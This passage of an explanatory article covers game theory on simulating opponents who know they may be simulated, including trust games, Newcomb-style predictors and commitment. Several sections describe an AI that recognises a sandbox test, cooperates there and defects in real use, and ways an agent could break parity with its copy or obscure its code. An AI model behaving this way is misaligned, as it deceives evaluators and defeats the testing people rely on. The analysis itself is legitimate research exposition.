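# Simulating an opponent who knows it may be simulated

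## What simulating an opponent means, and what changes when the opponent knows

In game theory and decision theory, simulating an opponent means running a copy of the opponent's decision procedure before making one's own move, and using the result to predict what the opponent will do. People can only approximate this by imagining themselves in each other's place, but anyone who has a computer program's code can actually run it. Prediction gets more complicated when the opponent knows it may be simulated, because it can then choose with the copy in mind, and the copy has the same knowledge.

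In a simple game, you and an opponent each pick one of ten paths without seeing the other's pick. The opponent wins if the picks match, and you win if they differ. An opponent who can only guess wins one time in ten. But an opponent who can first run an exact copy of you, see which path it takes, and pick the same one wins every time.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes this game with any number of options and a stake of 1 that the loser pays to the winner. With ten options, an opponent who guesses averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 per game. An opponent with the copy averages +1, so the copy is worth 1.8 per game to the opponent and costs you the same amount.

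If you know your opponent has a copy of you, resolving to switch paths at the last moment achieves nothing, because the copy makes the same resolution and switches too. You might instead randomise in a way the opponent cannot foresee, or look for some sign of whether you are the copy or the original and act on it. In a different game you might welcome the copy, because it lets the other side see that you mean to keep your word. Which of these options you have depends on what the opponent has copied.

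The simulator is the player who runs the copy. The simulated player is the opponent being copied, who also acts in the real game.

### The vocabulary of games

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In the ten-path game, a match is worth +1 to the simulator and −1 to the simulated player. The game is zero-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to zero.

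A pure strategy is a single action, such as "take path 7". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, such as "roll a ten-sided die and take the path with that number". When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. For example, the simulator's best response to someone who always takes path 7 is to take path 7.

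In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The ten-path game without simulation has one such equilibrium, in which both players roll the die. Against an opponent who rolls the die, every path gives the simulator one chance in ten and the simulated player nine in ten. More predictable play is not an equilibrium. If the simulated player favoured path 3, the simulator would always take path 3, and the simulated player would then want to avoid it.

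A Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first, and the other player sees the commitment and responds to it. The term goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work. If two friends want to meet and one tells the other that she is already at the café she prefers, she is the leader, and her friend's best response is to go there.

Simulation puts the simulated player in something like a Stackelberg leader's position, since the simulator sees the action and then responds. Kovařík and colleagues show that the connection is exact if somebody pays the simulator to simulate, so that the cost is below zero. The simulator would then always simulate, and the simulated player would in effect be a Stackelberg leader choosing a pure strategy. The likeness is weaker when simulation has a real cost. A Stackelberg follower normally sees the commitment, whereas a simulator decides whether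 to pay to see the action, and the simulated player does not find out whether it was simulated.

In the same model, the simulator always plays a best response to what it sees. It therefore can't threaten to punish an unwelcome action when doing so would leave it worse off, and the three researchers say this limits how widely their results apply.

### What a simulation reveals

Whether randomising protects the simulated player depends on how much the simulation reveals. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any randomisation, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player sends a program to play on its behalf and the other may analyse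 the program first.

Suppose the program picks each of the three moves with probability one third, using its own random number generator. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only these probabilities, which don't help the simulator. If pure-strategy simulation shows that the program will play rock this time, the simulator plays paper and wins.

The player could get the same frequencies by another route. It could keep three programs, one for each move, and draw lots for which to send. Someone who watched a thousand games would notice no difference. But now the draw is over before the simulator receives the program, so even mixed-strategy simulation gives the move away: it reveals "rock, with probability 1". A player who tosses a fair coin between the two methods ends up halfway. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the simulator's expected payoffs, before any cost of simulating,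 are these:

| How the simulated player randomises | No simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation | Pure-strategy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program that randomises as it plays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lots drawn among three one-move programs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss between these two methods | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the ten-path game, likewise, a simulated player whose program rolls the die during play keeps its nine-in-ten chance against mixed-strategy simulation but has no chance against pure-strategy simulation.

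The 2023 paper assumes the pure kind of simulation throughout. Kovařík and colleagues, writing a year later, think this will often be unrealistic, because a program may use a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict. Whether the simulator can predict it depends on how the randomness is generated. Most "random" numbers in computing come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the whole series. A device that measures physical noise doesn't use a seed, so its output can't be reproduced this way.

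### When a copy and its original can differ

The rest of the subject rests on one condition. What a program does depends on its code, the inputs it receives and its random seed:

action = f(code, inputs, seed)

A program run on the same inputs with the same seed produces the same action, however sophisticated its code. This also applies to modern AI. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest treating a large language model as a program whose output follows from its architecture, trained weights, prompt and sampling settings.

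Parity means that an agent does the same thing in simulation as in reality. If the formula is right, parity can fail only when one of the three ingredients differs between the two.

The inputs may differ. They include everything that reaches the program, such as the question, the date, the contents of its memory and how fast a website replies. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP had set the rejection to begin on a date several months after the update, so anyone who tried the updated printer in its first weeks would have noticed nothing.

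The randomness may be private. If the original takes its random numbers from a physical device, the copy draws its own numbers independently. Both still choose each action with the same probability, but they may act differently, so the simulator can achieve mixed-strategy simulation at best.

The simulated copy may also differ from the program the simulator will actually face. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the opponent might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

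An agent that wants to act differently from its copy can do so only if some input lets them tell which one they are. Suppose an agent plans to take path 10 if it is the copy and path 1 if it is real. The copy has the same plan, so without such an input, both reach the same conclusion about which they are and take the same path.

The condition also clarifies what it means for an opponent to "know". If a player knows only that the other side can simulate it, parity holds, because the copy knows this too. Parity fails if the copy learns that it is the copy, or if the original learns during the real game that the simulation has already happened, because one then has information that the other lacks and can act on it. The 2023 model excludes both cases by assuming that the simulated player either never learns whether the simulator has simulated it or cannot react to that fact. Its authors concede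 that this may be hard to arrange as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. A player that knows how the arrangement works, but not whether it is the simulated player or the real one, has what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty.

Most models also assume that payoffs depend only on real actions. The copy that picks path 4 neither wins nor loses, but its pick matters because the simulator will then take path 4 against the original. Kovarik and colleagues adopt this rule because they have in mind agents whose goals concern the real world. They take no position on whether events inside a simulation could matter in themselves.

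Without the rule, the incentives change. In a 2004 paper about a villain called Dr. Evil, the philosopher Adam Elga considered a threat to torture simulated copies. Such a threat works only on an agent that cares what happens to it inside the simulation. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give a case where simulated acts lead to fines in real dollars. A market regulator places copies of trading programs in a simulated exchange and fines those that use a forbidden strategy. The agent then has a reason to avoid that strategy even if nobody uses the simulation to predict anything.

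### Where the subject comes from

Philosophers first approached the problem as a puzzle about prediction. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked how someone should choose when the choice has already been predicted by a being that, as far as anyone knows, has never been wrong about such choices. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In later writing, the predictor usually follows a fixed rule rather than choosing strategically. Game theorists came to the problem through programs that can read each other's code. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, R. P. McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and if both players submit it, neither can gain by switching. Economists had meanwhile been asking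 what a commitment is worth when others must pay to see it. Felix Várdy's 2004 paper on that question studies what is now called pure-strategy simulation, and in the same year Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv analysed "games with espionage", in which a player buys an unreliable signal of the other's move. The 2023 paper by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer recast the question for AI agents, with one strategic player who may pay to simulate another, who chooses knowing that this may happen.

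### Who gains

There is no agreement on who benefits when one player can simulate another. One view is that accurate simulation favours the simulator. For zero-sum games, Kovařík and colleagues proved that, whatever simulation costs, no equilibrium leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off than without simulation. The opposite view is that being predicted favours the predicted player, who gets the advantages of a Stackelberg leader. The same paper contains a game in which the simulator would prefer not to be able to simulate. Others hold that a simulated player will beat the simulator if it can break parity, which means making its copy act differently from the original. A more speculative claim is that reasoners inside a simulation might choose their outputs to influence whoever relies on the prediction, for purposes beyond the game.

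Some expect good behaviour instead, because an agent that cannot tell a test from the real thing has reason to behave well in both. In models such as those of Kovařík and colleagues (2025) and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), an agent that misbehaves once in the test can lose the chance to act for real. Kovařík and colleagues also argue that simulation can benefit everyone when the players jointly watch nested simulations of their own game, because cooperation then becomes a possible equilibrium even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player ordinarily does better by betraying the other but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

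## The case that accurate simulation favours the simulator

If the other side's behaviour stays fixed, a player who can see its move before choosing should do at least as well as one who can't, since the player can ignore what it sees. But an opponent who knows about the simulation may behave differently, so the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues treats the decision to simulate as a move in the game.

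### A game with one extra action

Take any game in which two players choose their actions without seeing each other's choice. The simulation game is the same game with one more action for the simulator: pay a cost c, learn the simulated player's exact action, and play a best response to it. The simulated player gets no new action. If the simulated player has chosen action b, then:

simulator's payoff from simulating = best payoff available against b − c

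simulated player's payoff = whatever it gets when the simulator responds to b that way

The simulator has to decide whether to simulate the other player before it knows what the simulation will show. The other player knows the cost of simulation but not whether the simulator has simulated it.

If c is high enough, the simulator never simulates and the game is the same as before. This is certain once c exceeds the difference between the simulator's best possible payoff and the average payoff it can guarantee itself without simulating. In the ten-path game, that difference is 1.8. If the simulator is instead paid to simulate, it always does. In their 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because a subsidised simulator has a reason to do a careless job and keep part of the money.

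### What the information is worth

Between these extremes, the simulator compares the cost with the value of information, which is the extra payoff it expects from seeing the action before responding:

value of information = average payoff when responding to each action separately − best average payoff from a single response chosen blind

In symbols, if π(b) is the probability that the simulated player chooses b, and u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff when it plays a against b:

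VoI(π) = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u(a, b)

Suppose the simulated player in the ten-path game always takes path 7. The simulator wins by taking path 7 whether or not it sees the player's choice first, so seeing the choice is worth nothing. If the simulated player instead takes path 7 half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining nine paths, the best blind guess is still path 7, but its average payoff is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Seeing the choice guarantees a payoff of 1, so it is worth 1. If the simulated player rolls a ten-sided die, the value rises to 1.8.

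The simulator's payoff from simulating therefore equals its best payoff without simulating, plus the value of information, minus c. It always simulates if the information is worth more than c, and never does if it is worth less. A simulator that mixes between simulating and not simulating must be indifferent between them, so the value of information must equal c.

A simulator that mixes between simulating and not simulating does no better than if it never simulated and played its best blind response. If it still does better than in the original game, it does so because the possibility of simulation changes the other player's behaviour.

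### Games of pure conflict

The strongest result in the simulator's favour is the theorem by Kovařík and colleagues that, in zero-sum games, pure-strategy simulation never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player.

To prove this, let v be the simulator's equilibrium payoff in the original game, so the simulated player gets −v. The simulator can still guarantee itself an average of at least v by using its old actions. It will simulate only if doing so gives it at least as much after subtracting the simulation cost, so its average payoff never falls below v.

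When the simulator doesn't simulate, it plays a best response to the simulated player's probabilities, so the simulated player gets at most −v. When it does simulate, it can choose the most damaging reply to each action separately, instead of one reply that does well on average, which is at least as bad for the simulated player.

In the ten-path game, against someone who rolls the die, the simulator gets 1 − c by simulating and −0.8 by guessing, so it simulates every time if c is below 1.8. The simulated player then loses 1 whichever path it takes.

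| Cost of simulating | Simulator's payoff | Simulated player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Simulating takes 1.5 off the simulator's payoff, so the simulator gains only 0.3 compared with guessing, while the simulated player loses 1.8. A simulated player in this position would want to make that deduction as large as possible. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) suggest that it could do this by withholding details of its program or deliberately making the code hard to analyse.

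The theorem doesn't guarantee that the simulator will gain. In some zero-sum games, the simulated player's best strategy is a single action, which the simulator can work out without simulating. The proof also doesn't apply to games where the players' interests partly agree. In those games, the simulator's payoff without simulation may depend on the other player's goodwill, which simulation can destroy, and the simulator's best reply may be exactly what the simulated player wants.

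### The trust game

The main example in the 2023 paper is a game of this second kind. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she trusts Bobble and its AI cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect by faking a malfunction while it siphons off the whole $150,000. If Alice walks out instead, neither side gains or loses anything.

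Without simulation, Alice walks out. If she trusted Bobble, it would earn $150,000 by defecting and only $25,000 by cooperating, so it would do best to defect every time. If she doesn't trust it, defecting costs it nothing. Alice gains $25,000 from trusting Bobble if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so trusting is worthwhile only if Bobble defects at most 20% of the time (0.8 × $25,000 = 0.2 × $100,000). Both players therefore end up with nothing when they could have had $25,000 each.

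Bobble now shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it will do. If she simulates, she trusts an AI that cooperates and walks out on one that defects. In each cell, Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
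| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then responds | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating is not a stable outcome. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect. So in any equilibrium where Alice sometimes simulates, both players must randomise.

Bobble's defection rate, q, must leave Alice indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating:

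25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − 7

100q = 7, so q = 7%

Calculating the value of information gives the same answer. With a 7% defection rate, Alice would earn 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 before costs if she saw Bobble's choice first, and 23.25 − 7 = 16.25 if she trusted blindly. The difference of 7 equals the cost of the simulation.

Alice's simulation rate, s, must leave Bobble indifferent too. Cooperating earns it 25 whether or not she simulates. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates:

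25 = 150(1 − s)

1 − s = 1/6, so s = 5/6

The payoffs are now 16.25 for Alice and 25 for Bobble, compared with 0 each when simulation was impossible. In 600 such deals, the average results would be:

| What happens | Deals out of 600 | Alice, per deal | Bobble, per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She simulates, sees cooperation and trusts | 465 | 18 | 25 |
| She simulates, sees defection and walks out | 35 | −7 | 0 |
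| She trusts blindly and Bobble cooperates | 93 | 25 | 25 |
| She trusts blindly and Bobble defects | 7 | −100 | 150 |

Alice's total is 9,750, or 16.25 per deal, and Bobble's is 15,000, or 25 per deal. Bobble does as well as if it had promised to cooperate and Alice had believed it. Alice gets 8.75 less per deal than the 25 she would get from a partner she could trust without checking, and about two thirds of that shortfall is the cost of the programmer. So simulation makes the simulator better off here, but the simulated player gains more.

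The example extends to what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. They proved that in these games, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, some equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The proof assumes that whenever the simulator has two equally good responses, the simulated player does equally well under either. It also needs pure-strategy simulation, because in a simple trust game like Alice's, seeing only the probabilities doesn't help.

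The old outcome is still possible. If Alice expects Bobble to defect almost every time, she has no reason to spend $7,000 to confirm it, and if she is going to walk out anyway, Bobble has no reason to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues list this equilibrium at every positive simulation cost. At a cost of $7,000, Bobble could cooperate up to 28% of the time without giving Alice a reason to simulate, because a 28% chance of earning $25,000 is worth only $7,000.

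*The Fragility of Commitment*, an economics paper about leaders and followers, finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't observe it at all. These games include models of firms that compete on output or price. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for instance if they sometimes choose a worse action by mistake. The trust game, by contrast, has an equilibrium where the follower pays to look and both players gain.

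### Why cheaper simulation isn't used more often

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls. But the equation for her simulation rate, 25 = 150(1 − s), doesn't contain c. She has to simulate just often enough to keep Bobble from defecting outright, and Bobble's temptation doesn't depend on what she pays her programmer. Bobble's behaviour changes instead. Its defection rate is c/100, so it falls as simulation gets cheaper:

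| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |

Alice gains 1.25 for every 1 that the cost of simulation falls. At a cost of 20, Bobble defects 20% of the time, and Alice does no better than by walking out. Above that cost, she never simulates. She would have to simulate more often if Bobble had more to gain from defecting. If its payoff from defecting were 250 instead of 150, she would have to simulate 90% of the time.

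Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in every simulation game. A finite number of breakpoints divide the range of simulation costs into intervals. Within each interval, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator's strategy stays constant while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost. In the trust game, the breakpoints are 0 and 20.

Economists had found something similar when they modelled espionage. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) found that in games with two actions for each player, apart from degenerate cases, the price of information affects whether the spy buys any but not how much. An earlier version (Solan and Yariv, 1998) applied the model to established shops facing a new competitor. When spying is cheap enough, some of the shops fight the newcomer and others make room for it. As with Bobble's occasional defections, this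 variation gives the spy something to discover.

Bobble earns 25 whether simulation costs Alice 1 or 15, so it has no reason to reduce the cost within that range. But if the cost is above 20, Alice walks out and Bobble gets nothing, so Bobble should be willing to help lower it. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues mentions that a player who wants to be trusted could make its program easier to understand or cover part of the simulation cost.

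### When simulation hurts both players

The trust game works out well partly because Bobble has nothing to hide except whether it will defect. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which the simulated player needs to keep a secret. One player proposes a startup to a second player. If the second player agrees, the business succeeds and each earns 100. The second player then puts its share in a savings account with a four-letter password. The first player can leave the account alone or try one password.

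A correct guess raises the first player's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10, which is worse than not joining. A wrong guess sends the first player to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player would not risk a guess, and both players would keep their 100.

If the first player can simulate the second, the simulation reveals everything, including the password, and the theft adds 100 to the first player's payoff. Stealing is worthwhile if simulation costs less than 100. The second player foresees this and refuses to join, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. The first player would be better off without the ability to simulate, but it can't credibly promise not to use it.

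Whether simulation helps can therefore depend on its cost, and an intermediate cost may be best. The same paper combines the startup with a rigged guessing game. Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob, who then chooses which of the two they play. If simulation is impossible, Alice stays away because Bob would choose the rigged game. If it is free, Bob stays away because Alice would steal his password. But simulating is worth 300 to Alice if Bob has chosen the rigged game and only 100 if he has chosen the startup. At a cost of 101, stealing the password is not enough reason to simulate, but the risk that Bob has chosen the rigged game can be. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob almost always chooses the startup, so Alice averages about 100 and Bob about 75.

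No simple test separates the games where simulation helps from those where it does harm. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-hard in general to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. This means that no known method answers the question quickly for every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on how well the players could have done without simulation, which can itself be very hard to work out.

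Equilibria are easier to find in games where no two payoffs are equal. If simulating also lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, as Alice and Bobble do when she simulates. The time needed to find all the equilibria then grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

### What the model assumes about the simulated player

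In the model, the simulation is free of errors and covers every part of the other agent, and the other agent can't simulate the simulator back. The evidence for the benefits of simulation is also theoretical. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), as of February 2025 researchers had not studied these benefits with strategic agents in the real world.

The results also depend on the simulated agent not being able to recognise a simulation or react to it, which Kovařík and colleagues list as a limitation. If Bobble's AI could recognise the sandbox, it could cooperate there and defect once it had Alice's savings. Alice would pay 7 for the simulation, see the AI cooperate, trust it and lose another 100. If she suspected this, she would stop paying for simulations and walk out, and both players would be back at 0.

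## The case that being predicted favours the predicted player

In the trust game, only Alice could simulate, but Bobble gained more from the simulation than she did. A player who is certain to be simulated in effect moves first, like a Stackelberg leader. It can work out how the simulator would respond to each action and choose the one that leads to the response it likes best. It needs no contract or believable promise, because the simulation shows the simulator what the player will do.

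### The commitment game

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 paper with a small game in which the simulator would rather not be able to simulate. The simulator chooses U or D, the simulated player chooses L or R, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Simulated player: L | Simulated player: R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator: D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player does better playing L whatever the simulator does (3 instead of 2 against U, and 1 instead of 0 against D). The simulator knows this and plays D, so the simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1.

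Suppose somebody pays the simulator to simulate, so that it always does. If the simulated player chooses L, the simulator responds with D and the simulated player gets 1. If the simulated player chooses R, the simulator responds with U and the simulated player gets 2. It therefore chooses R, and the payoffs become 1 and 2, excluding the subsidy. Without simulation, a promise to play R would not be credible, because if the simulator believed it and played U, the other player could switch to L and get 3.

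If simulation is free, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the other player will choose R by mistake, simulating is better than playing D blindly, and R is the better choice against a player who always simulates.

Deducting a small amount from the simulator's payoff each time it simulates doesn't restore its advantage either. With a deduction of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while the simulated player chooses R 90% of the time. R always earns the simulated player 2, and L also averages 2, because it earns 3 when the simulator doesn't simulate and 1 when it does. The simulator averages 0.9, less than half of what it got when it couldn't simulate. The old equilibrium still exists, so whether the simulator does worse depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

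The same goes for Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both go straight, they crash. Without simulation, either driver might swerve, or both might randomise and sometimes crash. Subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium where the simulator swerves. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this can be bad, neutral or even good for the simulator, depending on what would have happened otherwise. For example, always swerving is better for the simulator than an equilibrium in which the drivers sometimes crash.

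Moving first helps the simulated player when the simulator's best response also suits that player, so it is no advantage in a game of pure conflict like the ten-path game.

### Committing to a probability

A player with a private source of randomness can commit to a probability as well as to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation that committing to a probability can give the predicted player nearly all the gains from a deal, and that the deal may then fall through.

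In their version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he would use to make a profit of $40,000. Bob sends a robot to deal with her. It either splits the profit or steals her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For $2,000, Alice can simulate the robot and learn the probability p that it will cooperate, but not what it will do this time. After simulating, she trusts it if her expected payoff is at least zero:

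20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0

120p ≥ 100, so p ≥ 5/6, or about 83.3%

A robot that Alice trusts earns Bob 20p + 100(1 − p), which rises as p falls, so he does best to set p just above 83.3%. If Alice trusts that robot, Bob averages about 33 and she averages almost nothing. If the robot always cooperated, they would each get 20.

If Alice were certain to simulate, Bob could keep this gain. But simulating costs her 2, and she would need a cooperation rate of 102/120, or 85%, to earn that back. Bob has no reason to offer 85%, because once Alice has paid, the money is gone whatever she does next, and she will trust an 84% robot just as readily. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't simulate. She won't trust the robot without simulating it either, because Bob would then send one that always defects. She therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

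Kovařík and colleagues proved that when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The simulated player can plan to respond harshly to every move except the one it wants. It can then make its response to that move less generous too, until the simulator gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself anyway. The simulator then has no reason to simulate.

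Alice can recover some bargaining power if she has a safer way to deal with Bob. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. With this partial trust, she and Bob get 10 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses only 25, which Bob gains, if it defects. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Her expected payoffs are now:

full trust: 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

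partial trust: 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25

Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when 120p − 100 ≥ 35p − 25, so p must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below this, Alice switches to partial trust and his average payoff drops from about 29 to about 12. He therefore stops at 88.2%, which leaves Alice with an average of about 5.9 before she pays for simulation.

There is now an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially. If simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2, the game's payoffs imply that Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. She averages about 3.4 and he averages about 17.2, so both do better than if she had walked out, but Bob still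 gets most of the gain.

### The number-demand game

Bob knows exactly what Alice will do with each probability he might show her. But a predicted player can also gain from knowing very little about the predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game that Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The program can fully simulate the human, and the human knows this.

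If neither could predict the other, 5 each would be an obvious guess, though any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium. With the simulation, the human can reason that the program will always take whatever is left:

| Human writes | Program's best response | Human gets | Program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |

The human writes 9 and the program writes 1. A demand of 10 would be riskier, because the program would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less.

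The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reprints their description and adds a smaller version with $3 to share. The discussion below the post shows that the predicted player can benefit even if the prediction is imperfect. Suppose each player demands either $1 or $2. Demanding $1 always earns $1, because the other player never demands more than $2. Demanding $2 earns $2 if the predictor foresees it and demands $1, and nothing if the predictor gets it wrong and demands $2. If the predictor is right with probability p, demanding $2 earns 2p dollars on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is above 50%.

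One commenter objects that perfect predictors add nothing here, since the outcome would be the same if one player showed its number and left the room. Another says that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken, but that making yourself less intelligent to get this advantage is as difficult as making any other commitment.

### An agent that computes its own prediction

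A predicted player can lose its advantage by predicting the predictor. This happens in "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, an open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only the closed box, or nothing if it expects the player to take both. A player who predictably takes only the closed box therefore gets $1,000,000, while one who predictably takes both gets $1,000.

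In the variant, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor and learn what is in the closed box before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, when a less powerful agent might have taken one box and received $1 million.

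The Alignment Forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits the puzzle to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Slepnev. It compares two cases in which the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. One player starts from stronger axioms, and the other can search through longer proofs.

In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms. It can prove that the predictor's conclusions are always true, and therefore that the closed box will be full if and only if the agent takes only that box. So it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

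In the second case, the agent can search through longer proofs but has the weaker axioms. It can work out what the predictor will do but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. If the closed box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the closed box is empty, it finds a proof that taking both yields $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so it still takes both. The predictor can prove in advance that the agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty.

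Computing power hurts the agent in the second case because the agent treats the prediction as a fact to respond to, like the program that sees a 9 and writes 1. One commenter partly defends this agent, saying it is arguably right to take both boxes because it can't establish that the predictor's reasoning is consistent.

### How a simulator might resist

The simplest response is to refuse to simulate. If the human in the number game knows that the program won't simulate them, writing 9 is risky, because a program that expects an even split will write 5 and both will get nothing. In the commitment game, a simulator that visibly destroyed its copy of the other player would get its payoff of 2 back.

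But refusing to look works only if the other player believes the refusal. A human who expects the program to look will write 9, and the program then gets $1 if it looks and nothing if it writes 5 blindly. A program that decides case by case will therefore look, and the human can count on this. A program that refuses also loses the benefits of simulation in games like the original trust game.

The simulator could instead look, but commit to its response beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection and illustrate it with blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The program can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. A program that waits until the virus is out and then compares the two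 losses will pay, so the researcher releases the virus. He doesn't release it if the program has already adopted a policy of refusing.

The program in the number game could likewise adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever number it predicts the human will write. A human who understood this would write 5 too. However, such a policy deters the blackmailer because he predicts the program accurately and acts on the prediction. The human has only a general idea of how the program works and may write 9 anyway, in which case the policy costs the program $1 without changing what the human writes. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the program already follows updateless decision theory, which selects policies, but it still predicts the 9 and writes 1.

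A less costly policy is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose the program considers 5 a fair share. When it sees a larger demand n, it writes 10 − n with a probability slightly below 5/n, and otherwise writes a number that leaves both with nothing. The human then expects slightly less than n × 5/n = 5, so no demand above 5 is worth making:

| Human demands | Program accepts just under | Human expects just under | Program expects just under |
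|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

This policy is forgiving when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If the human thinks 6 is a fair share, the two players still make a deal about five times in six. Against someone who will write 9 regardless, the program averages 56 cents, more than it would get by always refusing but less than the dollar it would get by always giving in. The human must not be able to predict the program's random choices, because the human could then save large demands for the times when the program will accept them.

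### The race to commit first

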